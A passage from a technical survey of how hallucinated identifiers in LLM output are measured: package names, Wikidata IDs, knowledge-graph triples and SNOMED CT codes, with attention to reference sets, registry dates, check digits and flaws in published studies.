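The error distorts comparisons between methods because it affects some more than others. With ordinary sampling, the rate was 24.7% with the standard library in the reference set and 32.3% without it. RAG therefore appears to lower the rate by 18 points if the check uses only the registry, but by about 13 if it includes the standard library. Greedy decoding and Self-Refine also swap ranks, though this may be chance, since Self-Refine's rate varied by more than a point between runs and the two methods are only 0.3 points apart when the standard library is included.

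Djire and colleagues conclude that previous work overstated Python's rates by up to 9.4 points. I don't think their experiment supports this, because they rescored only their own models' answers. Churilov searched for standard-library modules among the names that earlier versions of that study had flagged, and found none. Any pipeline that relies on the registry alone could flag standard-library modules by mistake, but some published rates are free of this error.

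The two ways to correct it give different rates. Djire and colleagues add the modules to the reference set, so `json` counts as a valid identifier. The detector in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* drops the modules before the lookup, which shrinks the denominator. With ordinary sampling, dropping them would raise the rate from 24.7% to roughly 27%.

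The program should also record where it found each name. `import json` is correct, but `pip install json` requests a package that the registry doesn't have. Some real packages also have one name in the registry and another in imports, so a name can be valid in an install command but wrong in an import. *LLM Ghostbusters* reports separate rates for packages that a model's code imports and packages that the model recommends, so readers can see how often each kind of error occurs.

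### Subject, relation and object hallucination

When a model builds a knowledge graph from text, it often writes plain names instead of identifiers. The program then has no identifiers to extract, and someone has to decide what the names should match.

Mihindukulasooriya, Tiwari and colleagues (2023), in *Text2KGBench*, set models this task. The model receives a sentence and an ontology, which here is a list of the concepts and relations that the graph may use. It must write the facts in the sentence as triples. For a set of triples T, a sentence x, concepts C and relations R, the benchmark's three hallucination metrics are:

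```
SH = (triples in T whose subject is found in neither x nor C) / |T|

OH = (triples in T whose object is found in neither x nor C) / |T|

RH = (triples in T whose relation is not in R) / |T|
```

SH, OH and RH stand for subject, object and relation hallucination, and |T| is the number of triples. A relation counts as hallucinated unless it exactly matches one in the ontology, so `directed` is counted if the ontology has `director`. For subjects and objects, the program first reduces words to their stems, so that "American" can match "America". It then checks whether the stemmed subject or object occurs anywhere in the sentence or the list of concepts. This check can miss hallucinated short names, since "Iran" occurs inside "Miranda".

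Only RH is an existence check in the sense used so far, because it compares the relation with a fixed list. SH and OH mostly measure whether the model took the subject and object from the sentence. One example sentence in the benchmark is about Schreck, a founding member of the Sturmabteilung, and the model names Hermann Göring as the subject. Göring existed, but he isn't in the sentence, so this counts as a subject hallucination. The benchmark also includes invented sentences, such as one about John Doe starring in *The Fake Movie*. A model that copies those names passes, although neither the actor nor the film exists.

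The rates of subject, object and relation hallucination (SH, OH and RH) can therefore agree by coincidence. For Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, all three were 17% on the Wikidata part of the benchmark. Within that part, SH was 26% and RH was 11% for films, while SH was 15% and RH was 41% for culture. Averaging the three metrics into one hallucination rate would combine two different faults.

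### Matching names by string or by judgement

Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues noticed that some of their subject hallucinations were false alarms. If the source sentence has "NATO" and the model writes "North Atlantic Treaty Organization", the strings don't match. Wesslund, Stenström and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports*, found that this problem can be large. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash extract triples from Volvo's 2024 annual report, five sentences at a time, and searched each passage for the exact subject and object.

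This strict test counted 65.2% of the subjects and 22.5% of the objects as hallucinated. Wesslund and colleagues checked the failures and found that the vast majority were false alarms. The model had often replaced a pronoun, or filled in an unstated subject, with the company's name. Fewer objects failed because many are amounts or dates, which a model can copy exactly.

When the exact search failed, they then had a language model read the passage and decide whether the name was present in substance. The measured rate of subject hallucination fell to 1.6%, and that of object hallucination fell to 0.24%.

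Most of that drop depends on the judge's decisions, and Wesslund and colleagues reviewed only ten of them by hand. All ten were right, but at the 95% confidence level that result is compatible with a judge that errs in up to about a quarter of cases. The judge accepted subjects in 63.6% of all triples, so if a quarter of those acceptances were wrong, subject hallucination would be about 17%. Reviewing a few hundred decisions would have narrowed this range considerably.

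The judge also seems to have changed what counts as a hallucination. Wesslund and colleagues illustrate the metric with a sentence about net cash that doesn't mention who holds it. By their definition, a model that supplies "The Group" as the subject has hallucinated. Yet they later describe filling in an unstated subject as legitimate and credit the judge with accepting such cases. The 65.2% is clearly too high as an estimate of invented subjects. The 1.6% is more plausible, but it is lower partly because the definition of a hallucination is more lenient.

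Opaque identifiers avoid this problem because they leave little room for variation. A model can call Eisenstein "S. M. Eisenstein", "the director" or "Эйзенштейн", and each may be acceptable, so someone has to judge whether the name fits. Nobody abbreviates or translates Q8003. Once the program has handled the prefix and case, it only has to check whether the identifier is in the reference set. Package names are readable, but they behave more like Q numbers. The Python registry ignores only differences in case and punctuation, so `google-protobuf` doesn't count as a variant of `protobuf`.

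## Choosing the reference set

Researchers check identifiers against one of four kinds of reference set: the identifiers in a benchmark, the schema or entries in the model's prompt, a dated snapshot of the knowledge base, or the live knowledge base. An identifier can pass one of these checks and fail another, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without the name and date of the reference set.

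### One identifier and four reference sets

Until October 3, 2025, Wikidata had an entry numbered Q124831300 for a project whose code is in the GitHub repository `dingocoin/dingocoin`. An administrator then deleted it. If a model wrote this number in January 2026, the four checks would give these verdicts:

| Reference set | Verdict | Question that the check answers |
|---|---|---|
| URIs in the benchmark LC-QuAD 2.0, from 2019 | absent | Could a gold query contain this identifier? |
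| Entries in the model's prompt | depends on the prompt | Did the model keep to the identifiers in its prompt? |
| Snapshot of Wikidata from September 2025 | exists | Did Wikidata have this entry on that date? |
| Live Wikidata | absent | Does Wikidata have this entry now? |

The benchmark cannot contain the number, because Wikidata's count had not reached 124 million in 2019.

The live verdict also depends on where the researcher looks. Wikidata's website no longer had the entry, but its public query service, which runs SPARQL queries on a separate copy of the data, still returned it. The entry stayed there for about six months, according to *Multiple deleted items still available in Wikidata Query Service* (2025), a ticket in Wikimedia Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's bug tracker. A RAG program that searched the query service could have put the deleted entry's number in the prompt.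 If the model then copied the number, a check against the prompt would have passed it.

The identifiers in a benchmark are the easiest set to obtain because they come with the questions. Like PGMR's memory, they leave out nearly all of the knowledge base. They can also go out of date. *QAWiki* (2026), a collection of questions and SPARQL queries about Wikidata, has a competition snapshot dated April 8, 2026. Wikidata can still change after that date, so if an editor later deletes an entry, a gold query can contain an identifier that fails a live check.

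A snapshot of the whole knowledge base lets other researchers repeat the check years later and get the same verdicts. Langlais needed a frozen copy of Wikidata for a related reason (*Wikidata Search Traces*, 2026). Langlais makes questions harder by replacing a named thing with conditions that identify it, and confirms after each step that only one entry fits. An edit to the live database could make a second entry fit.

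A snapshot lacks anything that editors added after it was taken. A live check shows whether an identifier works today, but nobody can repeat it once the knowledge base has changed, so the researcher should store the responses with their dates.

### The schema in the prompt

A company's private database is unlikely to be in a model's training data, so developers often describe it in the prompt. The description lists the tables and columns, or the classes (types of thing) and relations of a knowledge graph. This list can serve as the reference set for those names, and the check then tests whether the model used only names on the list.

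Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023), in *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, ran an early experiment of this kind with GPT-4. They wrote 43 questions about 13 tables of insurance data. In one condition, the prompt contained the table definitions and GPT-4 wrote SQL. In the other, the prompt contained an ontology describing the same data as a knowledge graph, and GPT-4 wrote SPARQL. Over repeated runs, an average of 16.7% of the SQL queries and 54.2% of the SPARQL queries gave the right answer.

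Sequeda and colleagues then read inaccurate queries by hand. The SQL queries contained invented column names, but in the SPARQL queries they saw no invented class or property (a property is a relation or attribute). Instead, some SPARQL queries went straight from one class to another when the data required a step in between, and others followed a property in the wrong direction.

This is limited evidence that models invent fewer names in SPARQL. Sequeda and colleagues do not report how often each error occurred, and they mention seeing ChatGPT invent properties for similar requests. They could not explain why the results differed between SQL and SPARQL, since both prompts had the same structure and asked for a query that would run unchanged.

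Part of the difference between SQL and SPARQL may come from how the errors were defined. A column counted as invented if it did not exist "in the corresponding table", so a real column name attached to the wrong table could fail the check. A knowledge-graph property does not belong to one table, so a SPARQL query that wrongly looks for a claim's number on the insurance policy may contain only existing identifiers. The same misunderstanding can therefore count as a hallucination in SQL and as a wrong path in SPARQL. A fair comparison requires either checking both against a plain list of names or checking in both whether each name is valid in its position.

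The prompt is also an incomplete reference set for some parts of a query. GPT-4's SQL sometimes filtered a column by a value that did not occur in the database. The prompt described the columns but did not list their values, so detecting this error required checking the database.

### Identifiers from the wrong knowledge base

An identifier can exist in Wikidata and still be invalid in the knowledge graph that the query is for. Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs*, studied this by disguising Wikidata as an unknown graph. They gave 11 open models, with 7 to 123 billion parameters, the same questions with three kinds of prompt. For the question "Who developed Skype?", the prompts differed as follows:

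| Prompt | Graph named in the prompt | Identifiers in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | Wikidata | none |
| With identifiers | Wikidata | `wd:Q40984` is Skype, `wdt:P178` is developer |
| Masked | none | `kg:6211` is Skype, `kg:1548` is developer |

The masked numbers are random, so a model can use them only by copying them from the prompt. If it writes `wd:Q40984` instead, a check against Wikidata accepts it, although nothing in the prompt suggests the graph contains it. The same check would reject `kg:6211`, which is correct. The right reference set here is the short list in the prompt, and the program has to keep the prefixes to check identifiers against it.

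Gashkov and colleagues report that the models wrote Wikidata URIs in response to masked prompts, which they take as evidence that the models were reproducing memorised data. On QALD-9-plus, a widely used benchmark, they report this error in 8% to 32% of queries, depending on the model. On MCWQ, which is less widely used and therefore less likely to have been memorised, the range is 0% to 16%.

These percentages are hard to interpret because it is unclear what total they are based on. The same table's shares of invalid queries match the paper's other results only if the total includes queries from all three prompts. Only masked prompts could lead to this error, and they produced about a third of that total. If the percentages for Wikidata URIs use the same total, 32% would mean that nearly every masked query contained one. That would be surprising, because the models seem to have remembered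 few Wikidata identifiers. Given the question alone, the best model answered only 30 of 471 questions correctly.

The order of the steps may be responsible. Gashkov and colleagues recorded which mask stood for which Wikidata URI so that they could restore the URIs after the model had written its query. If they searched for Wikidata URIs after that step, they would have found the restored ones. One of their examples fits this explanation, because the query contains made-up readable relations such as `kg:is_moon_of_Jupiter` but also `wd:Q61702557`, an eight-digit number that the model would have had to recall exactly if the URI had not been restored. The low figures for MCWQ fit only if the masks there stayed in place, which would also explain why no model answered more than 2 of that benchmark's 155 masked questions correctly.

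Some models may still have written Wikidata URIs from memory, but these figures don't show how often. A researcher can avoid this ambiguity by running the existence check on the model's original output, before any program translates or repairs the identifiers.

### Which date to use

Reference sets for package names go out of date quickly. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) reports 604,814 packages in the Python registry on January 30, 2025, and Churilov reports about 857,000 in July 2026. A list from the earlier date would lack at least 250,000 of the later names. The JavaScript registry, npm, grew from about 3.4 million to 4.2 million packages over the same period.

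Krishna and colleagues date the reference set to the model's knowledge cutoff, when its training data ends. They count a package as hallucinated if the registry doesn't list it or if it was first registered after the cutoff. They reason that the model could not have learned about a package registered later, so a match with the registry must be a coincidence or the work of someone who registered a name that models tend to invent. They collected the release dates of packages along with their names, which let them reconstruct the list for any date.

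When a developer doesn't publish a training cutoff, Krishna and colleagues count a package as hallucinated if it was first registered less than 90 days before the model's release. This rule can be too lenient. If the training data ended a year before the release, packages registered in the next nine months would be treated as if they were in that data.

Churilov instead asks whether the package existed when the model wrote its name. The following table compares the rules for a hypothetical model that has a cutoff of January 2026 and wrote its answers in April 2026. A researcher then looks up the names in November.

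| Someone registered the package in | List from 2025 | At the cutoff | When the model wrote it | On the day of the lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | exists | exists | exists | exists |
| March 2026 | absent | absent | exists | exists |
| June 2026 | absent | absent | absent | exists |
| never | absent | absent | absent | absent |

The cutoff rule suits a study of what a model learned in training. But it gives each model its own reference set, and it would wrongly count a new package as hallucinated if the model found it through a web search. Churilov's rule suits a study of what happens to users, because it shows whether an installation command would have found a package at the time. Using the day of the lookup is the least satisfactory choice, because the measured rate can fall even if the model's answers stay the same.

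### Churilov's check against the live registries

The five models in Churilov's study generated their answers between April 22 and 28, 2026. Earlier versions of the study checked the package names against 2025 lists. For the November 2026 version, Churilov wrote down the rules in advance and then looked up each remaining name in the live registries.

The program used two lookup methods for each registry. For Python, it queried two separate interfaces of the registry. For JavaScript, it queried npm and a separate package database, deps.dev. It translated the servers' response codes into three verdicts:

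- **Exists:** the server returned code 200, which means that it found the package.
- **Absent:** the server returned code 404, which means that it found nothing.
- **Unknown:** anything else happened, such as a timeout or a refusal because of too many requests.

The program ran in two rounds, on November 7 and 8, at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as absent only if both methods found it absent in both rounds. If the methods disagreed, the name counted as unknown. Without the "unknown" verdict, a program could record a server failure as a hallucination. The precaution made little difference here, because none of the 14,821 requests met a server error or a rate limit.

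For each package that did exist in November, the program compared its creation date with the time the model wrote the name. The name was valid if the package was older, and a hallucination that someone had later registered if the package was newer. Of the 2,464 names that reached this stage, 21 remained unknown.

Churilov took a Python package's creation date from the earliest file upload still visible, so the date can be too late if the owner has deleted older files. Packages that disappeared between April and November are harder to handle. Churilov put withdrawn JavaScript packages in a separate category and searched a database of malicious packages. But if the owner of a harmless Python package deleted it entirely in those months, the registry would return 404 and the name would count as invented. A copy of the registry's list from the day the models wrote their answers would have prevented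 this error.

The new check lowered every model's rate by about a fifth, but outdated lists were not the main reason. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of hallucinated mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098, for these reasons:

| Reason for removal | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Correct import of a real package | 189 |
| Package already existed when the model wrote its name | 51 |
| Name that the registry would not accept | 44 |
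| Unknown | 11 |
| Spelling variant of a real package | 1 |

Correct imports account for almost two thirds of the drop. Import names can differ from registry names (the package PyYAML is imported as `yaml`), so even an up-to-date list of registry names is an incomplete reference set for import statements. Churilov added a published table that matches about 1,157 common import names to their packages. If a model had also tried to install a package under the import name, Churilov kept the name as a candidate, because the installation command would request that name. Rarer import names are not in the table and still count as hallucinations.

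The outdated lists caused only 51 of the 296 removals, despite the registry's rapid growth. Models probably name mostly older and better-known packages, which a list from the previous year already contains.

The correction had a similar effect on the list of names that all five models invented. Churilov originally reported 127 such names, which was wrong because the stored data contained 139. The new check removed 35 of those, and Churilov now reports 104. Of the 35 removed, 26 came from correct import statements, five belonged to packages that already existed, one was an extraction error, and three were unknown.

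### When someone registers an invented name

By November, someone had registered 25 (about 1%) of the 2,282 distinct names that were hallucinations in April. A new check that ignored dates would count those 25 as valid, which would slightly lower the measured rate even though the models' answers had not changed.

Registration makes the error more dangerous for users. An installation command usually fails with an error if the name is unregistered, but once someone registers it, the command installs that person's code. Attackers can exploit this by registering names that models often invent, which security researchers call slopsquatting. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers may have registered some to keep attackers from taking the names.

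A list of the names that all five models had invented was accidentally public from April 30 to November 7, 2026, which let Churilov test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. People registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% in both groups. The main comparison, which used similar names from the two groups, could have detected only a rise from 1% to about 10% or more, so a smaller effect remains possible.

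An existence check also doesn't show a package's history. The models suggested at least 23 names that had once belonged to malware. For 13 of them, npm had replaced the malicious package with a harmless placeholder, so the names still exist in the registry and would pass the check. Churilov put these names in a separate category.

Later registrations can also corrupt methods that use the registry to train models. *LLM Ghostbusters*, for example, uses it to label names as valid or hallucinated. If an attacker registers an invented name before the labelling, the method labels that name as valid. Churilov's figures suggest that this is rare, though an attacker might concentrate on the names that models invent most often. Checking names against a list from before the attack would avoid this error.

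### Redirects and deletions in Wikidata

Code the City's *Getting rid of duplicates on Wikidata* (2023) describes merging three entries for the same government directorate, Marine Scotland. The merge turns two of the three identifiers into redirects. Those two would be missing from a reference set of current entries but present in one that includes redirects. Both choices are reasonable, but they give different rates, so the researcher has to state which one applies.

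A model can easily learn the old number of a merged Wikidata item, because the merge doesn't update every page that uses that number. In one case reported on Wikimedia Phabricator, an editor merged Q30007380 into Q18689466, but the page for a portrait on Wikimedia Commons kept the old number.

Deleted numbers are harder to handle because they no longer lead to an entry. Some belonged to entries that should never have existed, others to ordinary duplicates. Before Wikidata supported redirects, administrators had to delete an entry after merging it, according to a comment on Wikimedia Phabricator. An old snapshot can show that Wikidata once assigned those numbers.

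The query service adds errors of its own because it can miss changes. Wikidata sends each edit to the service as a message, and a program updates the service's copy of the data. If Wikidata never sends the message, the copy stays wrong until someone notices. Engineers concluded that this had happened to the deleted entry Q124831300. Merges can fail in the same way, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *SPARQL shows redirect with original data months after merge* (2025) documents a redirect that still had its old data in the query service. Rebuilding the whole copy would correct such errors, but it takes one to two months, sometimes longer.

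### The split of Wikidata's query service

Since May 9, 2025, the main query service has covered only part of Wikidata. The graph had grown to more than 16 billion triples, too many for the database software to handle reliably, according to Wikidata's *SPARQL query service/WDQS graph split*. The Wikimedia Foundation therefore moved the entries for scholarly articles to a second service with its own address. *The Wikidata Query Service Split and its Impact on the Scholarly Graph* (Lubiana, Rasberry and Mietchen, 2025) reports that scholarly data made up more than half of all the triples.

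A program that looks up entries only in the main service will now wrongly classify the identifiers of scholarly articles as hallucinated. It has to query both services before it can report an identifier as absent. The split can also break correct queries. For example, a query that combines data about a journal article with data about the author's birthplace has to request data from both services. A gold query written before the split may not do this, and can then return an incomplete or empty result even though every identifier in it exists.

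The split affected only the query service. Wikidata's website and its other programming interfaces still cover every entry and avoid the delays and missed deletions in the query service's copy, so they are better for checking whether an entry currently exists. For a repeatable check, a researcher can download a full copy of the database and record its date.

Researchers should also record when they used the query service. The foundation kept an unsplit version running for users who needed more time, then switched it off on January 20, 2026, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Decommission WDQS full graph endpoint (wdqs2009)* (2025) shows. The team responsible has since proposed new database software, QLever, which loaded the entire dataset in tests described in Wikidata's *New Database Backend for WDQS*. The target for the move is summer 2027, according to The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written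 by Wikipedia's editors.

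## Sorting the identifiers that fail the check

If an identifier is missing from the reference set, the model may have invented it, or it may be retired or belong to another edition or vocabulary. These failures have different remedies, so a researcher needs a fixed procedure for telling them apart. SNOMED CT, a vocabulary of clinical terms, is a good example because a program can find many invalid codes from their digits alone.

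### Five questions for each code

After setting aside placeholders, a program can put these questions to each code in order:

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is the code well formed? | It can't be a SNOMED CT code. Look it up in other vocabularies. |
| Is its check digit right? | No edition can contain it. Count it as nonexistent. |
| Is it in the reference set? | Look it up in other editions and releases. If none has it, count it as nonexistent. |
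| Is it active? | Count it as retired. |
| Does it belong to the intended edition? | Count it as a code from another edition. |

The last question matters only if the reference set combines several editions. A code that passes every step does exist, but it may still refer to the wrong thing. Wikidata's identifiers have no check digit, so for those the program goes straight from the format check to the lookup.

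The researcher has to name both the edition and the date of the SNOMED CT release. HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data, notes that no single distribution contains every SNOMED CT code. SNOMED International, which owns the vocabulary, publishes an International Edition, and national bodies add their own codes to it. The US Edition of March 2025 had 378,285 active concepts, about 7,400 more than the International Edition it builds on, according to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Managed Service* (2025).

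### The parts of a SNOMED CT code

The code for persistent asthma in the US Edition is 5281000124103. SNOMED International's *Namespaces* uses it to show the parts of a long code:

| Part | Digits | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Item number | 528 | which entry this is within the namespace |
| Namespace | 1000124 | who created the code, here the US National Library of Medicine |
| Partition | 10 | that the code is for a concept and has a namespace |
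| Check digit | 3 | whether the other digits are likely to be correct |

A code that originates in the International Edition has no namespace, and its partition is 00 if it identifies a concept. SNOMED International's *Partition Identifier* lists seven permitted partition values. Other values mark descriptions (the wordings for a concept) and relationships between concepts. A code with partition 01 can be valid but still be the wrong kind, because it identifies a wording instead of a concept.

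A well-formed SNOMED CT code contains only digits, is 6 to 18 digits long, doesn't start with zero, and has a permitted partition. If it has a namespace, a program can also check the namespace against the International Edition's list of allocated namespaces, described in SNOMED International's *Namespace-Identifier*. None of the digits indicates what the code means, so the codes are as opaque as Wikidata's.

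### Working out a check digit

The check digit exists to catch typing errors. A plain sum of the digits would miss swapped digits, since 12 and 21 have the same sum. SNOMED CT uses a method by the mathematician Jacobus Verhoeff, which SNOMED International's *Check digit computation* sets out with code. It relies on two tables:

```
F:  0→1  1→5  2→7  3→6  4→2  5→8  6→3  7→0  8→9  9→4

D     0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9
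  0   0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9
  1   1 2 3 4 0 6 7 8 9 5
  2   2 3 4 0 1 7 8 9 5 6
  3   3 4 0 1 2 8 9 5 6 7
  4   4 0 1 2 3 9 5 6 7 8
  5   5 9 8 7 6 0 4 3 2 1
  6   6 5 9 8 7 1 0 4 3 2
  7   7 6 5 9 8 2 1 0 4 3
  8   8 7 6 5 9 3 2 1 0 4
  9   9 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 0
```

The program reads the code from right to left, counting positions from 0, and keeps a running value that starts at 0. At each position it does two things:

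1. It applies F to the digit as many times as the position number, so not at all at position 0 and twice at position 2.
2. It looks up the new running value in D, in the row for the old running value and the column for the replaced digit.

The code passes if the final value is 0. D is the multiplication table for the rotations and reflections of a pentagon, where the order of two moves can affect the result. Because order matters and the replacement depends on position, the method detects every swap of two different neighboring digits. It also detects every change to a single digit.

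For 100005, the lowest number that SNOMED International can give to a concept, the steps are:

| Position | Digit | After F | Running value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 → 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 → 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 9 → 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 4 → 7 |
| 4 | 0 | 9 | 7 → 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 → 0 |

The final value is 0, so the check digit is right. For 100006, the same steps end at 1, so no edition can contain that code. For any beginning, exactly one of the ten possible final digits is right, so a random guess passes one time in ten.

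### Retired codes and codes from other editions

Whether a retired code counts as an error depends on the task. SNOMED CT's maintainers retire concepts that are duplicates, ambiguous, erroneous or outdated, according to the *SNOMED CT Inactives Fact sheet v1.0*. Clinical software should stop offering them for new entries, but nobody has to recode old records that contain them. A retired code is therefore an error when a model is coding a new note, but it may be the right code when the model is searching old records.

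SNOMED CT also links many retired codes to possible successors, and HL7 describes how closely the successor matches the retired code for each kind of link. "Same as" and "replaced by" links lead to an equal or equivalent concept, so a program can make the substitution. "Possibly equivalent to" links are inexact, so a person should decide whether to substitute.

Codes from other editions are real, but the intended users may not have them. For example, 17311000168105 is an Australian code for the painkiller Panadol. It is well formed and its check digit is correct, but an American hospital's software may not recognize it.

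The namespace doesn't reliably identify such cases. When SNOMED International adopts a code from a national or company edition, the code keeps its original namespace, as SNOMED International's *Promotion and Demotion* explains. A code with a foreign namespace can therefore belong to the International Edition and every national edition built on it. The program has to look up the whole code in the intended edition.

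### Born and colleagues' experiment

In a study of clinical codes, Born and colleagues measured how often frontier models produce each kind of failure. The study used 272 hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records. The test portion has 68 summaries, with 24,087 phrases that have a gold SNOMED CT code. The reference set was the March 2025 US Edition.

GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each did the task in four ways:

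- **Phrases supplied:** The model received the note and the position of every phrase to code, 50 phrases at a time. It had to write a code for each one.
- **End to end:** The model found the phrases itself and gave the position of each by counting characters, which language models do badly.
- **Mentions:** The model found the phrases itself but identified each by its text and occurrence, such as the third "hypertension".
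- **RAG:** The model listed the phrases without codes. A search program then found the five concepts whose names were most similar to each phrase, and the model chose among them.

The table gives two rates for each condition. The first counts every code the model wrote, including repetitions, and the second counts each distinct code once.

| Nonexistent codes (all / distinct) | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
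|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases supplied | 14.28% / 38.19% | 13.57% / 34.47% | 19.34% / 52.50% |
| End to end | 12.21% / 19.47% | 13.61% / 42.21% | 18.84% / 55.04% |
| Mentions | 13.61% / 28.31% | 10.89% / 24.94% | 17.79% / 34.53% |
| RAG | 0% / 0% | 0.003% / 0.02% | 0.003% / 0.02% |

Without RAG, 11% to 19% of all codes and 19% to 55% of distinct codes did not exist. Born and colleagues lead with the higher range, describing "20–55% of generated codes" as invalid. This is the rate among distinct codes, although a reader would naturally take it to mean the rate among all the codes that the models wrote.

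The distinct rate is higher because the models repeated real codes more often than invented ones. A few invented codes appeared many times, and a great many appeared only a few times each. A code's rarity isn't enough to show that it was invented, because most real codes in the outputs were also rare.

The abstract also reports that supplying the right phrases paradoxically made hallucination worse, but the effect is small and inconsistent. Compared with the mentions condition, supplying the phrases raised the share of all codes that did not exist by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. Compared with the end-to-end condition, it made no real difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered the distinct rate for both Claude models. A likely reason for the increases is that a model choosing its own phrases can skip the difficult ones, while a model given the phrases had to code them all.

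### Phrases that led to invented codes

The invented codes clustered around abbreviations for blood measurements, possibly because no valid code existed for such phrases. To test this, Born and colleagues took the 100 phrases with the most hallucinations in each condition and checked whether each phrase had a gold code anywhere in the data. When the models chose their own phrases, between 50% and 81% of the 100 had a gold code, so a valid code was available for at least half of them.

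Invented codes were hardly more likely for rare concepts than for common ones (the correlation was −0.04). They were slightly more likely for more specific concepts, with a correlation of 0.09 between hallucination and depth in SNOMED CT's hierarchy. Neither rarity nor specificity helps much in predicting where a model will fail.

### Why the nonexistent codes failed

Without RAG, 96% to 99% of the distinct nonexistent codes were malformed, meaning they broke SNOMED CT's format rules. This figure is the share of distinct codes that were malformed (18.7% to 54.5%) divided by the share that did not exist, which was at most 1.3 percentage points higher in each condition. In most conditions, more than 99% of the hallucinated codes had a wrong check digit.

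The paper's conclusion gives a very different figure, saying that "roughly one-third" of the erroneous codes were malformed. This figure seems to use the wrong denominator, since malformed codes make up 36% of all distinct codes, on average across the nine conditions without RAG. The next sentence of the conclusion has the same problem. It gives 4.5% as the retired share of erroneous codes, but the tables show about that share among all distinct codes.

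GPT-5.2 also produced codes with an invalid partition, which made up 27% of its hallucinated codes in the mentions condition. Some of these may have come from LOINC, a vocabulary for laboratory tests and other measurements, whose codes have a hyphen where SNOMED CT codes have part of the partition. For MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell, GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote 787-2, a correct LOINC code, and sometimes 33728-7, the LOINC code for the largest dimension of a tumor. Both fail the check against SNOMED CT, but a program could convert the first into a usable answer.

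The models also invented about a dozen namespaces, such as 3000119, which SNOMED International has not given to anyone.

The age of the reference set matters little here because so many codes were malformed. Born and colleagues describe the March 2025 release as current at the time of the experiments, but it can't have been. The National Library of Medicine announced the next release on September 2, 2025 (*September 2025 SNOMED CT US Edition Available for Download*, 2025), before GPT-5.2 came out on December 11 (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.2*, 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Some codes may therefore have been valid ones added after the March release. But a malformed code can't be in any release, so an up-to-date list could lower the distinct rates by 1.3 points at most.

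### Codes whose verdict depends on the rule

Between 3.6% and 4.7% of the distinct codes that the models wrote without RAG were retired. Born and colleagues do not say whether they counted these as nonexistent, but their figures show that they did not. For Claude Opus 4.6 in the mentions condition, 24.80% of distinct codes were malformed and another 4.70% were retired, for a total of 29.50%. The reported rate of nonexistent codes is lower, at 24.94%. Counting retired codes as nonexistent would raise it to 29.64%.

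RAG reduced the share of retired codes to about 0.6%. Some remained, which suggests that the search index still contained retired concepts. Filtering the index by date and status before the search would probably have removed most of them.

Codes with other organizations' namespaces appeared in every condition without RAG. Depending on the condition, GPT-5.2 used five to eight namespaces, Claude Opus 4.6 two to seven, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 five to ten. When Claude Opus 4.6 used only two, they belonged to the UK's National Health Service and Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare company.

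Born and colleagues warn that mixing codes from different organizations could make a model's output less useful. Their tables suggest that the problem is small, at least for codes that American software would not recognize. Real codes from other editions fall among the well-formed codes that are absent from the US release, and that whole group makes up between 0.1% and 1.3% of distinct codes. Most of the other codes with foreign namespaces must have been malformed or present in the US release.

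Amazon's Comprehend Medical also fits this explanation. Its codes had 14 namespaces from four continents, yet none counted as nonexistent. If Born and colleagues checked these codes the same way as the others, they were all in the US release. A program that rejected codes by namespace would have marked many of them as errors.

### Right, wrong and nonexistent codes

When the models received the phrases, Born and colleagues also measured how many codes matched the gold code. Subtracting these and the nonexistent codes from the total leaves the codes that existed but were wrong:

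| Phrases supplied | Nonexistent | Existing but wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.3% | 55.9% | 29.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 41.1% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 41.9% | 38.8% |

About 80% of GPT-5.2's errors would pass an existence check. The hallucination rate is also a poor guide to which model is most accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented more codes than GPT-5.2 but also got more right. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 differ by less than one percentage point in their rates of nonexistent codes, but by 15 points in their rates of correct codes.

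The proportions of the two kinds of error vary with the task. In *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, GPT-5 produced nonexistent codes about as often as it misused real ones when coding reports of brain tumor operations.

The middle column of the table probably overstates the models' mistakes, because of how Born and colleagues made the gold annotations. They work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing system for clinical coding, and they used that system to annotate the summaries again. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed 13% of the new annotations as incorrect or unsuitable. The rest took priority wherever they overlapped with the original annotations by medical professionals.

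This changed some of the answers counted as correct. In one list of blood results, the original annotation for chloride was "Chloride measurement, blood", and the new one is "Serum chloride measurement". A model that chose the same code as the human annotators would now be marked wrong. Born and colleagues acknowledge that the new annotations favor their own system. They include its scores only as an upper bound and print them in gray to show that the comparison is unfair.

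The share of nonexistent codes is much less susceptible to this bias because it depends on the models' outputs and the list of valid codes. The gold annotations affect it only by determining which phrases the models receive.

### The effect of RAG

RAG almost eliminated nonexistent codes, but its effect on accuracy is less clear. Born and colleagues conclude that RAG severely limits recall, the share of gold annotations that a model finds. Precision, the share of a model's answers that are correct, fell even more. The table compares the mentions condition with RAG, and its last column gives a third score, character overlap. This is the number of characters that both the model and the gold annotations assign to a concept, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it, averaged over concepts.

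| Mentions → RAG | Precision | Recall | Character overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
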